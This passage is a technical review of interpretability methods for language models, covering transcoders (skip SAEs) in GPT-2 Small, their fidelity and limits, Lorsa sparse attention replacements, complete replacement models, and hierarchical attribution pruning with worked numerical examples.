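Like an MLP, a skip SAE is two matrices with a nonlinear function in between. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this similarity but argue that sparsity gives the skip SAE an "interpretable basis", meaning that a person can understand its hidden units, and that the connections between features are the same on every input, which they call "edge invariance".

The main argument for replacing the MLP with a skip SAE is that neurons are hard to interpret. An active skip SAE feature is linear in the upstream features because ReLU leaves it unchanged, but the input to an MLP neuron is linear in them too, and the connection from one neuron to a neuron in a later layer is also a fixed product of weights. If neurons were easy to interpret, one could stop at each neuron, say what it represents and continue from there, without replacing the MLP. The nonlinearity is an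 obstacle only because one has to trace through the neurons to reach something interpretable. In a skip SAE, the trace can stop at the hidden units because they are the features.

Sparsity also has the practical benefit of leaving fewer units to trace. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP, and nearly all of them have some output on every token. Its skip SAEs average between 20 and 95 active features per token.

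The case therefore depends on the features being interpretable, and Ge and colleagues concede in a footnote that not all of them are. Some evidence comes from a comparison by Dunefsky and colleagues, who call this kind of dictionary a transcoder. They took 50 random features from a transcoder in layer 15 of the language model Pythia-410M and 50 from an ordinary SAE on the input of the same MLP. They shuffled the features and judged each from the texts that activated it most, without knowing which dictionary it came from. They considered 41 transcoder features interpretable, 8 possibly so and 1 not, compared with 38, 8 and 4 for the SAE.

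That is a good result for the transcoder, although a feature's strongest examples may look more consistent than its weaker ones.

### How invariant the edges are

Edge invariance lets one study connections without choosing an input. Dunefsky and colleagues derive the same product as Ge and colleagues and split it into the upstream feature's strength, which depends on the input, and $w \cdot d_i$, which doesn't. Comparing a feature's encoder row with the token embeddings, as they do for attention heads, also shows which tokens would activate it directly. For one feature in GPT-2 Small's first MLP, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are fragments of surnames, mostly Polish.

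Ge and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. If the main contributor to a feature is active again on another input, they expect the feature to be active again too, unless new upstream features with negative edges oppose it. Their equation for this has no bias and no scale. With both included, the activation of feature $j$ before ReLU is

$$\tilde{f}_j = \frac{1}{s} \Bigl( \sum_i f_i\,(w_j \cdot d_i) + w_j \cdot \varepsilon + w_j \cdot p \Bigr) + b_j ,$$

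where $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the upstream reconstruction errors, $p$ is the position embedding, $b_j$ is the encoder bias and $s$ is a scale that depends on the token.

The bias sets a threshold that the summed contributions must exceed for the feature to activate. Suppose the main contributor adds 3, two weaker ones add 1 each, and the bias is −3.5, so the feature has an activation of 1.5. On another input, the main contributor still adds 3 but the other two are absent. The total is then −0.5, so the feature is off even though there is no new negative contribution. The same can happen if the main contributor is active but weaker than before. A large edge therefore shows that one feature can help activate another, but that feature may not be enough on its own.

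The scale $s$ comes from normalisation. If Ge and colleagues rescale each token's input to a length of $\sqrt{768}$, as their description suggests, then $s$ is the original length divided by $\sqrt{768}$. LayerNorm does almost the same thing, since dividing a zero-mean vector by its standard deviation also gives it a length of $\sqrt{768}$. So moving the dictionary's input from one side of LayerNorm to the other would not remove $s$.

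For example, if an upstream feature has strength 8, its edge weight is 0.5 and the target has a bias of −1.5, then when $s$ is 2 the contribution is 2 and the target's activation is 0.5. If other features double the length of the stream, $s$ becomes 4, the contribution falls to 1 and the target is off. As with LayerNorm, those other features can turn the target off even if their own edge weights are zero, and a graph of direct contributions has no edge for this effect.

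This leaves a narrower but still useful invariance. The sign of $w_j \cdot d_i$ is fixed, and so is the ratio between the edge weights of two upstream features at the same token. The scale multiplies all contributions at that token by the same factor, so it doesn't change which one is largest, but it does change their size relative to the bias. Connections through an attention head also vary with the head's attention weights.

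Ge and colleagues also state that the linear guarantee covers only a single step. Over two or more steps, an intermediate feature can switch off and block the route.

### How well the skip SAEs imitate the MLPs

All of this describes the skip SAEs, and it applies to GPT-2 Small only to the extent that they approximate its MLPs. The first version of the GPT-2 paper, from May 2024, reported that skip SAEs fit the MLP outputs better than ordinary SAEs did in 8 of the 12 layers. This is encouraging because an ordinary SAE has the easier task of reconstructing an output that it receives as input.

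The table below gives the figures for each skip SAE. The share of loss recovered is defined as it was for the attention dictionaries, with zero corresponding to the ablated MLP. The last column gives the model's loss when that skip SAE replaces the MLP, so lower is better.

| Layer | Variance explained | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Loss with the skip SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | 20 | 99.7% | 3.192 |
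| 1 | 82.0% | 49 | 86.4% | 3.182 |
| 2 | 86.3% | 51 | 81.2% | 3.185 |
| 3 | 76.6% | 57 | 83.4% | 3.187 |
| 4 | 73.4% | 76 | 80.1% | 3.189 |
| 5 | 73.5% | 84 | 84.2% | 3.188 |
| 6 | 72.8% | 90 | 82.9% | 3.191 |
| 7 | 73.2% | 86 | 81.9% | 3.191 |
| 8 | 74.1% | 87 | 83.3% | 3.191 |
| 9 | 75.9% | 90 | 81.9% | 3.193 |
| 10 | 79.7% | 95 | 81.6% | 3.199 |
| 11 | 80.3% | 79 | 77.3% | 3.217 |

In the middle layers, about a quarter of the variance in the MLP's output is reconstruction error. That part still reaches later layers, but a trace can't show where it came from.

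The percentages in the loss-recovered column are hard to compare across layers because their zero point, the loss with that layer's MLP ablated, differs. Layer 0 recovers 99.7% and layer 1 only 86.4%, yet the model's loss is higher with layer 0's skip SAE than with layer 1's. Ablating the first MLP evidently damages GPT-2 Small so much that almost any imperfection looks minor by comparison. Layer 0's 99.7% is therefore weaker evidence of a faithful copy than it appears to be.

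A bigger limitation is that Ge and colleagues measured these losses with one dictionary in place at a time and report no loss for all twelve skip SAEs together. The linear computation graph covers all twelve MLPs, and they drop every reconstruction error when they isolate a circuit. With all twelve skip SAEs in place, each layer would receive an input that the layers below had already distorted, so the loss could be much higher than the individual measurements suggest. Keeping the errors as separate terms avoids this distortion but leaves part of every activation unexplained.

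Dunefsky and colleagues independently compared transcoders with ordinary SAEs. For a single layer of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, they trained several dictionaries of each type with different sparsity penalties, then measured the model's loss on 3.2 million tokens with each dictionary in place. At a given number of active features, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better in all three models, and the gap seemed to grow with model size. However, they had chosen the learning rate by testing transcoders, and they warn that SAEs might have done as well with better tuning.

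### Two names for one method

Ge and colleagues used the name skip SAE in May 2024 and changed it to transcoder in a revision that July. Both names refer to the same dictionaries, and the revision still uses the old name in its conclusion and in the caption of its table of MLP results. "Skip" referred to the dictionary's jump over the MLP, from its input to its output.

The name now invites confusion with the *skip transcoder*, a later variant that adds a linear bypass from input to output:

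$$\hat{y} = W_D f + W_S x .$$

The matrix $W_S$ captures the linear part of the MLP's behaviour, and the sparse features capture the rest. In a trace, $W_S$ would add a route that passes through no feature. Ge and colleagues' skip SAEs have no such matrix.

The revision describes transcoders as a new method and doesn't cite Dunefsky and colleagues, who independently used the same idea to trace circuits and presented their work at NeurIPS in 2024. The idea predates both groups' work. Dunefsky and colleagues credit two earlier proposals, by Templeton and colleagues under the name "predicting future activations" and by Li and colleagues as "MLP stretchers", and say that neither explored the idea in detail. They claim only the method of circuit analysis and the evidence that transcoders work as their own contributions.

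### Features that are neurons in disguise

The argument for replacing the MLP assumes that its neurons are a poor basis for interpretation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) questions this. It examines 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and finds that many of the transcoders' features are near copies of individual neurons.

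These models have gated MLPs. Each neuron computes two numbers from the stream, applies a nonlinear function to one of them, and outputs their product, so it has two input directions. When the neuron is strongly active, it responds approximately to a single direction, which is the sum of the two if its output is positive and their difference if it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski count the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate units. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of one unit, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, where 1 means identical directions.

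Neuron features are rare in early layers and common from about the middle of the model. In the late layers of the Gemma models, their share of the dictionary rises from 5.9% in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest. They are active much more often than other features, so their share of all feature activations is higher, at 57.9% and 82.8% respectively. Shabalin and Piotrowski built graphs of the features behind particular outputs. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes for every transcoder but one.

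Shabalin and Piotrowski give several reasons to think that features that nearly copy a neuron are among the most interesting parts of a transcoder. One concerns the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the input would change the output. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's is about 0.3, whether they use all the transcoder's features or only the neuron features. With only the other features, it is about 0.05.

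They also trained pairs of transcoders for this layer that differed only in their random starting point. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, 9,800 reappeared in the other, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features each, only 22,000 reappeared, of which 10,500 were neuron features. So most features beyond the neuron features depend on the random starting point. In one of the two training setups, many of these features also stayed close to their random initial directions.

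The Jacobian result is the most troubling for tracing. A skip SAE's edges are exact for the skip SAE, but a dictionary can reproduce an MLP's outputs fairly well and still respond differently to its inputs. If a similarity of 0.3 is typical, many edges into transcoder features may have no counterpart in the MLP. He and colleagues' fixed-gate approximation avoids this weakness because it uses the MLP's own weights. For a ReLU network, its coefficients come directly from the true Jacobian. But those coefficients describe the MLP on only one input, and getting coefficients that carry over to other inputs means tracing a skip SAE's imitation of the MLP instead.

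Neurons have had mixed results as a replacement for transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons on each token and passed the result through a trained linear map. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. They take this as evidence that much of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Without the trained map, however, the neurons did badly on both measures, so the better predictions depended on the map.

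Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on interpretability when the test used only their strongest activations. They scored noticeably worse when the test covered the full range, because a neuron's weaker activations mix several meanings. Transcoders were also far better at representing specific phrases. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature had its strongest activation on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while neurons almost never did. To translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons with mixed meanings in layer 22. The transcoder had built cleaner features for the colour from these neurons.

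These results weaken the claim that a transcoder's units are interpretable and an MLP's neurons aren't. In late layers, much of the transcoder's basis is the neuron basis, limited to the neurons' stronger activations. In early layers, the problem is instead that most features aren't neurons, and it is harder to know whether they correspond to anything in the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain about this and note that they tested only small changes to the input, not full interventions on features.

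It's unclear how far this applies to the OpenMOSS circuits. GPT-2 Small is much smaller than the models in the study, its MLPs aren't gated, and Ge and colleagues used an L1 penalty, while Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders enforced sparsity in other ways. Ge and colleagues' skip SAEs started with eight features for each neuron, which leaves plenty of room for copies of neurons as well as other features, but nobody seems to have counted the copies.

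The closest evidence for this model instead favors transcoder features over neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the two in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model should continue with a later year. They ranked both by how much their activations varied between prompts, kept only the top few and ablated the rest. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder's features did better than the neurons, and a handful were enough to recover most of the model's performance. Adding the 24th feature, which raised all years about equally, sharply reduced the transcoder's performance, but leaving it out restored the advantage. They didn't give the neurons separate positive and negative sides or a trained linear map, as Shabalin and Piotrowski later did, so GPT-2 Small still lacks a fairer comparison.

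## Explaining which tokens a head attends to

When attention patterns are held fixed, a trace can show that a feature moved from token 3 to token 9 through a certain head, but not why the head attended to token 3. To explain that, He et al. and Ge et al. split the head's attention score for two tokens into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. The split is exact, but the softmax limits what a score can explain. Many heads also do several unrelated things at once, so the OpenMOSS team later trained sparse replacements for whole attention layers.

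### A score as a sum over pairs

With the residual streams written as columns and $M = W_Q W_K^\top$, the score of attending token $i$ for attended token $j$ is $s_{ij} = x_i^\top M x_j$. Substituting the sum of features for each stream and multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_p \sum_q f_{i,p}\, f_{j,q} \,\bigl( d_p^\top M d_q \bigr) + r_{ij} .$$

Here $p$ runs over the features active at token $i$ and $q$ over those active at token $j$. The remainder $r_{ij}$ collects every term with a reconstruction error, a position embedding or a bias on at least one side. Each pair's contribution is divided by LayerNorm's scale at each token, which the formula leaves out, and by a constant that depends on the head's width.

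Because the score is a product, each contribution comes from a pair of features, one at each token. A feature at the attending token raises the score only if the attended token has a feature that the head matches with it. He et al. call this "resonance" between the two streams.

The bracket contains only weights, so for GPT-2 one can list which pairs of features raise a given head's attention score before choosing a prompt. In models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, the bracket also varies with the distance between the tokens.

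The remainder can matter too. GPT-2's heads add a constant bias to every query, and when this bias matches a feature at the attended token, it raises the score regardless of the attending token. Ge and colleagues name a bias as the main reason one head in layer 1 attends to brackets from everywhere.

In layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, about 1,560 features are active at each token, so one attention score in one head involves about 2.4 million feature pairs. It is easier to start with the total for each feature at the attending token, $f_{i,p}\, d_p^\top M x_j$, and then split only the large totals into pairs.

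For a small example, take a two-dimensional stream and features $u$ and $v$ with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. At token 1, $u$ has strength 2 and $v$ has strength 3. At token 2, $u$ has strength 2 and $v$ has strength 1. Token 2 can attend to token 1 or to itself, through a head with

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -0.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The pair of $u$ at token 2 and $v$ at token 1 contributes $2 \times 3 \times 1 = 6$ to the score for token 1. The other contributions follow in the same way:

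| Feature at token 2 (attending) | Feature at the attended token | Score for token 1 | Score for token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | $u$ | 4 | 4 |
| $u$ | $v$ | 6 | 2 |
| $v$ | $u$ | −1 | −1 |
| $v$ | $v$ | −3 | −1 |
| All pairs | | 6 | 4 |

The softmax turns scores of 6 and 4 into attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. In the score for token 1, the attending token's $u$ totals 10 and its $v$ totals −4. Grouping by the attended token's features instead gives 3 for each feature. Each set of totals sums to the score of 6, so adding the two sets together would count the score twice.

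### Tracing in two steps

Ge and colleagues start from a target such as a logit and trace it back through the OV circuits and transcoders, holding every attention pattern fixed. They then choose the heads that matter most and split their attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. The features in the pairs that contribute most become new targets, which they trace back through the layers below in the same way.

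Suppose the trace of a logit leads to a head in layer 9 that copied a name from token 4 to the last token. Its attention score for those two tokens might come mainly from one pair of features. The feature at token 4 might depend on a head in layer 3 that copied something from token 3, so that head's score has to be explained too. Ge and colleagues note that this step may need to be repeated several times. The process ends because each score depends only on the layers below it.

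The result is a set of linear graphs linked by attention scores. A feature's contribution is part of the logit in the first graph but part of an attention score in the next, so the two contributions are in different units. This makes it hard to state the total influence of a feature that affects both, such as a name feature that raises a head's attention score and is also copied by that head. The first graph includes only the effect of copying.

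He et al. justify holding the attention pattern fixed by arguing that the QK and OV circuits are independent. The two circuits have separate weights, but they read the same residual stream, so the same features can affect both.

### What the softmax hides

The attention weight depends on the scores of all the tokens that token $i$ can attend to:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}} .$$

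A complete explanation of one score may therefore not explain the weight. If the example had another earlier token with a score of 7, the weight on token 1 would fall from 0.88 to 0.26, even though token 1's score and all the pairs that contribute to it would stay the same.

A large contribution to the score may also have no effect on the pattern. The pair of $u$ with $u$ contributes 4 of the 6 points in token 1's score, but it also adds 4 to token 2's score. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so this pair does not affect where the head attends, even though it would rank second if pairs were ranked by token 1's score alone.

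One can avoid this by comparing two tokens, because the ratio of their weights depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\ln \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik} .$$

This difference is again an exact sum over pairs. In the example, $u$ with $v$ contributes 4, $v$ with $v$ contributes −2 and the other pairs contribute nothing, so the difference is 2. The comparison explains why the head attended more to one token than to another, but in a long prompt the researcher has to choose which token to compare against, and different choices can give different explanations. Ge and colleagues instead split the score for a single token into contributions from pairs.

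The softmax can also saturate. If one token scores 10 points higher than the only other candidate, its weight is 0.99995. Removing a pair that accounts for 4 of those points lowers the weight only to 0.998. A pair can therefore dominate the explanation even though the head would have attended to the same token without it.

### One function, several heads

These problems arise even if every head has a single clear purpose, and many heads don't. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that an attention layer may perform many more functions than it has heads, so that one head takes part in several functions and one function is spread over several heads. They call this attention superposition.

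One attention head can serve several functions. Earlier work identified successor heads by their ability to turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but these heads also help with acronyms, copying and finding a larger number. Most heads are harder to interpret. He, Wang and colleagues cite work that tried to interpret every head in GPT-2 and failed for more than 90% of them.

Some of the evidence that functions are spread over heads comes from the kind of trace that the first OpenMOSS paper introduced. In Othello-GPT and in the work of Kissane and colleagues, several heads jointly contributed to individual features of attention dictionaries. This supports attention superposition only if each such feature is one function, which He, Wang and colleagues acknowledge they assume. Researchers at Anthropic had also constructed a case in which two heads together carried out five known functions.

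This complicates the two-step procedure. If half of a feature's activation came through one head and half through another, both scores need explaining, and neither necessarily contains the whole reason the information moved. Each score also includes feature pairs that serve the head's other functions. Splitting a score by feature finds the pairs that contribute to it but can't show which function each pair serves.

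### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He, Wang and colleagues responded by replacing the attention layer, much as a transcoder replaces an MLP. Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) reads the same input as the original layer and has thousands of heads, of which only a few are active on each token. The OV circuit of each head has one dimension: the head reads a single number from each token and writes along a single direction. For head $h$,

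$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h \,\bigl( w_v^h \cdot x_j \bigr), \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = \sum_{h \in \mathrm{TopK}_i} z_i^h \, w_o^h .$$

The vector $w_v^h$ determines what the head reads, $A_{ij}^h$ is its attention weight, and $w_o^h$ is the direction it writes in. The head's activation is $z_i^h$, which is like a feature's strength in an SAE. At each token, only the $K$ heads with the largest activations contribute to the output.

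Training minimises the mean squared error between Lorsa's output and the original attention layer's output. The loss doesn't require a Lorsa head to attend where any original head attends, and He, Wang and colleagues report that Lorsa's QK circuits don't simply copy the original ones. Lorsa needs this difference to separate functions that the original heads mix. But it also means that matching the output doesn't guarantee that Lorsa's attention patterns reflect how the original model chose which tokens to attend to. The same doubt applies to transcoders, which are trained to imitate the output of MLPs.

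Lorsa heads are easier to trace because each has only one attention pattern. A Lorsa head's activation is a sum over tokens alone, whereas an ordinary attention feature's is a sum over both heads and tokens. A researcher therefore has only one set of attention scores to explain when studying why information moved.

He, Wang and colleagues trained Lorsa on every layer of two language models, Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B, with these sizes per layer:

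| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate Lorsa QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters, Lorsa layer | 18 million | 512 million |

There are far fewer QK circuits than heads because each group of 64 heads in Pythia, or 128 in Llama, shares one. He, Wang and colleagues would have preferred QK circuits with few dimensions as well, but performance dropped sharply when they reduced the dimension, so they kept it at its original size and shared the weights to limit the number of parameters. They acknowledge that a group of heads sharing a QK circuit is almost the same as one ordinary head with a sparsity constraint on what it copies.

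Lorsa has about 500 to 1,000 times as many heads as the original layer but only eight times as many attention patterns, so it separates what heads copy much more finely than where they attend. All 64 heads in a Pythia group have the same attention scores. Splitting a score into feature pairs therefore can't explain why one head in the group is active and another isn't, because that depends on what each head reads. He, Wang and colleagues list the shared attention patterns as a significant limitation, and add that some groups have no clear shared theme.

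It is also unclear whether attention consists of units with one-dimensional OV circuits. An update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, leaves open whether attention features need several dimensions in the QK or OV circuit and how far they spread across layers. Researchers at Anthropic had begun with a similar replacement layer before turning to narrower studies.

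### What the Lorsa heads do

He, Wang and colleagues measured interpretability with an automated test in which a language model explains a unit from examples and the explanation is scored. In Pythia-160M, they compared Lorsa heads with the features of equally large SAEs 24 times, with 100 units in each group. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 comparisons, lower in 3 and about the same in 15. This is good evidence that Lorsa heads are about as easy to interpret as SAE features, though both scored worse in deeper layers.

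Lorsa also recovered known types of attention head, often in narrower versions. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. One Lorsa head does this only when the next word is "you", and its function is spread almost equally over two of Pythia's original induction heads. He, Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of all Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads. This supports attention superposition, although for most Lorsa heads it may still be reasonable to look for the function in a single original head.

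Llama-3.1-8B has a family of Lorsa heads for arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", six of them bring the two numbers to the last token, three for each number. For the first number, one head responds to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

He, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which measures a component's effect along chosen routes, to find the heads for specific tasks. They removed one Lorsa head's output at a time and let the change reach the model's output only through residual connections and MLPs. Lorsa makes patch-free traces easier to read, but the researchers still relied on interventions to decide which heads mattered.

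He, Wang and colleagues (2026) published a later version under the same title at the International Conference on Learning Representations. In it, they describe a new type of attention head, the subtoken induction head, which works with characters instead of whole tokens. They also replaced all the layers of a toy transformer with sparse ones and report that this revealed clean circuits across the whole model.

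Connections between Lorsa heads were harder to find in larger models. In the original model, an induction head depends on an earlier head that records which token came before, and its QK circuit matches against this record. He, Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that their early attempts to find pairs of Lorsa heads with this kind of connection had failed. The two-step procedure depends on such connections whenever it traces a score back to an earlier attention layer.

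### Complete Replacement Models

OpenMOSS next combined Lorsa with transcoders in the Complete Replacement Model (CRM), which replaces every attention layer with Lorsa and every MLP with a transcoder. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's attribution graphs, which replace only the MLPs. The news for OpenMOSS's software library, *Llamascopium*, lists the CRM on 12 February 2026 under the report title *Bridging the Attention Gap*.

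In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring language model features, could generate CRM graphs for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* labels the Lorsa layers "16k" and "k64", which correspond to about 16,000 heads per layer and 64 active heads per token.

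Lorsa heads appear in these graphs as triangles and transcoder features as circles. When a user selects a Lorsa head, a panel lists the features and feature pairs that contributed most to its attention scores. The contributions of single features are the totals from the decomposition above, and those of pairs are its individual terms. The website provides this breakdown for any Lorsa head in the graph, whereas Ge and colleagues had to choose heads and split their scores in a separate analysis.

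An edge into an attention feature in the GPT-2 graph was a sum over all the heads in a layer, but an edge into a Lorsa head depends on that head's pattern alone. For upstream feature $k$ at token $j$, its contribution is

$$A_{ij}^h \, f_{k,j} \,\bigl( w_v^h \cdot d_k \bigr),$$

apart from LayerNorm's scale.

This contribution is linear in the upstream feature only while $A_{ij}^h$ stays constant. A linear graph of a CRM therefore still has to hold the attention pattern constant, along with LayerNorm's scale, although the pattern now belongs to a Lorsa head. The listed feature pairs help explain each score, but the scores still pass through a softmax to produce the pattern.

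The drawback is that a CRM imitates the attention layers as well as the MLPs. Lorsa can therefore leave part of an attention layer's output unexplained and also misrepresent how the heads produced it. In Ge and colleagues' trace, the attention dictionaries could leave output unexplained but couldn't misrepresent how the heads produced it, because the trace used GPT-2's actual OV weights and recorded attention patterns.

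As with the skip SAEs, the most informative measure of fidelity would be the model's loss with all the replacements in place at once. Lin and colleagues don't report this for Qwen3-1.7B in their announcement. He, Wang and colleagues found earlier that Lorsa and an SAE for the same attention layer tend to have large errors on the same tokens, and that the errors point in similar directions. Lorsa therefore probably misses some of what the attention dictionaries failed to reconstruct.

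## Hierarchical attribution: pruning during the backward pass

Even with sparse dictionaries, the graph of active features for one prompt is too large to read. On a 14-token prompt, the attention dictionaries and skip SAEs that Ge and colleagues trained for GPT-2 Small have about 26,000 active features in total, and most matter little for any one output. In small local circuits, Ge and colleagues trace direct contributions by hand. For larger circuits, they developed hierarchical attribution, which scores each feature's effect on a chosen target and removes the weak ones during a single backward pass. They also prove a theorem that lets them measure how much of the target the remaining features account for without running the model again.

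### The graph and the attribution score

Each input has its own graph. A node $v$ is a feature that is active at a particular token, and $a_v$ is its activation. An edge from $v$ to $u$ has a weight $k_{v,u}$, the amount that each unit of $v$ directly contributes to $u$. The activation of any node with incoming edges is

$$a_u = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{v \to u} k_{v,u}\, a_v\Bigr) .$$

The root $t$ is the target, either a logit or a feature in an intermediate layer. Leaves are nodes without incoming edges. Ge and colleagues treat the word-embedding features and the position embedding as interpretable leaves, and the dictionaries' reconstruction errors as uninterpretable ones. They remove all the error leaves before pruning.

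The attribution score of a node is its activation times the gradient of the target with respect to it:

$$\mathrm{attr}_v = a_v \cdot \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_v} .$$

(The paper's definition has this derivative upside down, but the pseudocode computes the version above.) Multiplying the edge weights along each path from $v$ to $t$ and summing over all paths gives the derivative. The score is therefore the feature's total contribution to the target, direct and indirect, in the target's units. If the target is a logit, a feature with a score of 2 contributes 2 to it.

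Apart from its sign, this is the same product that attribution patching uses with a replacement value of zero, but the gradient is more reliable here. With attention patterns held fixed, the only nonlinear functions left in the feature graph are the ReLUs of active features, and each has a constant slope of 1 while its feature stays active.

### Removing nodes along the way

The simplest way to prune is to score every node in one backward pass and then remove those below a threshold $\tau$. Ge and colleagues attribute this approach to most earlier work and cite ACDC, an automated circuit-finding method by Conmy and colleagues, as one of two examples. ACDC doesn't really fit, because *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* describes it as a compute-intensive greedy search that ablates each edge to estimate its importance.

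The trouble with pruning afterward is that a node's score may depend on paths through nodes that the threshold removes. Hierarchical attribution avoids this by removing nodes before their scores can affect anything upstream. It works as follows:

1. Set the target's gradient to 1.
2. Move back to the next node, in an order that reaches each node only after every node it feeds into.
3. Add up the gradients of the nodes it feeds into, each multiplied by the edge weight: $g_v = \sum_{v \to u} k_{v,u}\, g_u$.
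4. Multiply $g_v$ by $a_v$. If the result is below $\tau$, drop the node and set $g_v$ to zero. Otherwise, keep the node and record the result as its score.
5. Continue until every node has had its turn. The circuit consists of the target, the kept nodes and all the edges between them.

This is ordinary backpropagation except for the reset to zero in step 4, which prevents features from getting credit for their effects through dropped nodes. Ge and colleagues argue that such credit shouldn't count because it depends on nodes outside the final circuit.

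They describe the search as breadth-first in style, but step 2 uses a stricter order. A feature can feed the target both directly and through features in later layers. A plain breadth-first search would reach such a feature after one step, before deciding whether to keep the features on its longer paths. Going backward one dictionary at a time avoids this problem because features in the same dictionary never feed into each other.

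Each threshold needs its own backward pass, because every removal can change the scores in earlier layers. With the standard method, one set of scores works for all thresholds.

Both methods score nodes, which takes much less compute than scoring individual edges. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces transcoder features in an image generator and needs a separate backward pass for the edges into each feature. It allows up to 1,000 passes for one graph, which takes about 40 minutes on an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

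### A graph with five nodes and a target

A small example graph shows how the two pruning methods differ. This graph, a second one later, and the objections based on them are independent analysis, not results from Ge and colleagues.

Suppose a model has four input features. On this input $x_2$ is off, so it has no node, and the other three are leaves with $x_1 = 5$, $x_3 = 4$ and $x_4 = 4$. Two intermediate features feed the target:

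$$m_1 = x_1 = 5, \qquad m_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - 0.75\,x_4) = 1, \qquad t = m_1 + m_2 = 6 .$$

The gradient at both intermediate features is 1. The gradient at $x_4$ is −0.75, so its score is −3. At a threshold of 2, the methods give these results:

| Node | Activation | Full score | Standard pruning | Hierarchical attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m_1$ | 5 | 5 | keeps | keeps |
| $m_2$ | 1 | 1 | drops | drops |
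| $x_1$ | 5 | 5 | keeps | keeps |
| $x_3$ | 4 | 4 | keeps | drops |
| $x_4$ | 4 | −3 | drops | drops |

The only path from $x_3$ to the target goes through $m_2$. The standard method prunes $m_2$ but keeps $x_3$, which no longer has any path to the target. Hierarchical attribution has already set $m_2$'s gradient to zero by the time it reaches $x_3$, so $x_3$ scores zero and is pruned too. Each pruned graph contributes 5 to the target, or 83% of its value, but the standard method keeps three nodes and hierarchical attribution keeps two.

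A feature can score higher than the node it feeds, as $x_3$ does here, when something else cancels part of its effect. This is probably common, since thousands of features make positive and negative contributions.

Another way to deal with stranded nodes is to prune first, then discard everything that no longer connects to the target. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study of why language models fail on realistic benchmarks, uses this approach. In the example above, it gives the same circuit as hierarchical attribution. The results differ if the threshold is 2 and a leaf contributes 1.5 through a node that stays and 1.5 through one that is pruned. Pruning first keeps the leaf, because its full score is 3 and it still has a path to the target. Hierarchical attribution counts only the 1.5 through the remaining node, so it drops the leaf.

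The stricter rule can miss important inputs whose influence is spread thinly. If a leaf contributes 10 to the target through ten intermediate features, each with a score of 1, a threshold of 2 removes all ten. Hierarchical attribution then gives the leaf a score of zero, although it may be the most important input. The standard method would keep the leaf but no path from it to the target, so the researcher would have no usable circuit but could still see that the leaf matters. With hierarchical attribution, the researcher could infer from a low total for the remaining graph that something is missing, but could not identify it from that total.

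### The threshold removes every inhibitor

Hierarchical attribution compares each node's signed score with a threshold, which Ge and colleagues require to be positive. The method therefore prunes every node with a negative score, however large its effect.

In the example, lowering the threshold to 0.5 brings back $m_2$ and $x_3$ but not $x_4$, which has a score of −3. The remaining leaves have scores of 5 and 4, which sum to 9, or 150% of the target's actual value of 6. No positive threshold gives 6. The sum is 9 at or below a threshold of 1 and 5 between 1 and 5, and above 5 no leaves remain. Comparing the absolute value of the score with the threshold, as Mazur and colleagues do for their edges, would keep $x_4$ at 0.5 and give 6.

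The standard method has the same problem if it uses signed scores. But when hierarchical attribution drops an inhibitor, it also removes every feature whose only path to the target leads through that inhibitor, including features that help the target by suppressing the inhibitor.

The resulting circuit mostly shows what pushes the target up. That's enough for some questions, but it can't explain why a feature's activation is 6 instead of 9, or why it is weaker on one input than on another. Ge and colleagues did find inhibiting features in their bracket circuit by looking at direct contributions.

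### Why the leaf scores add up

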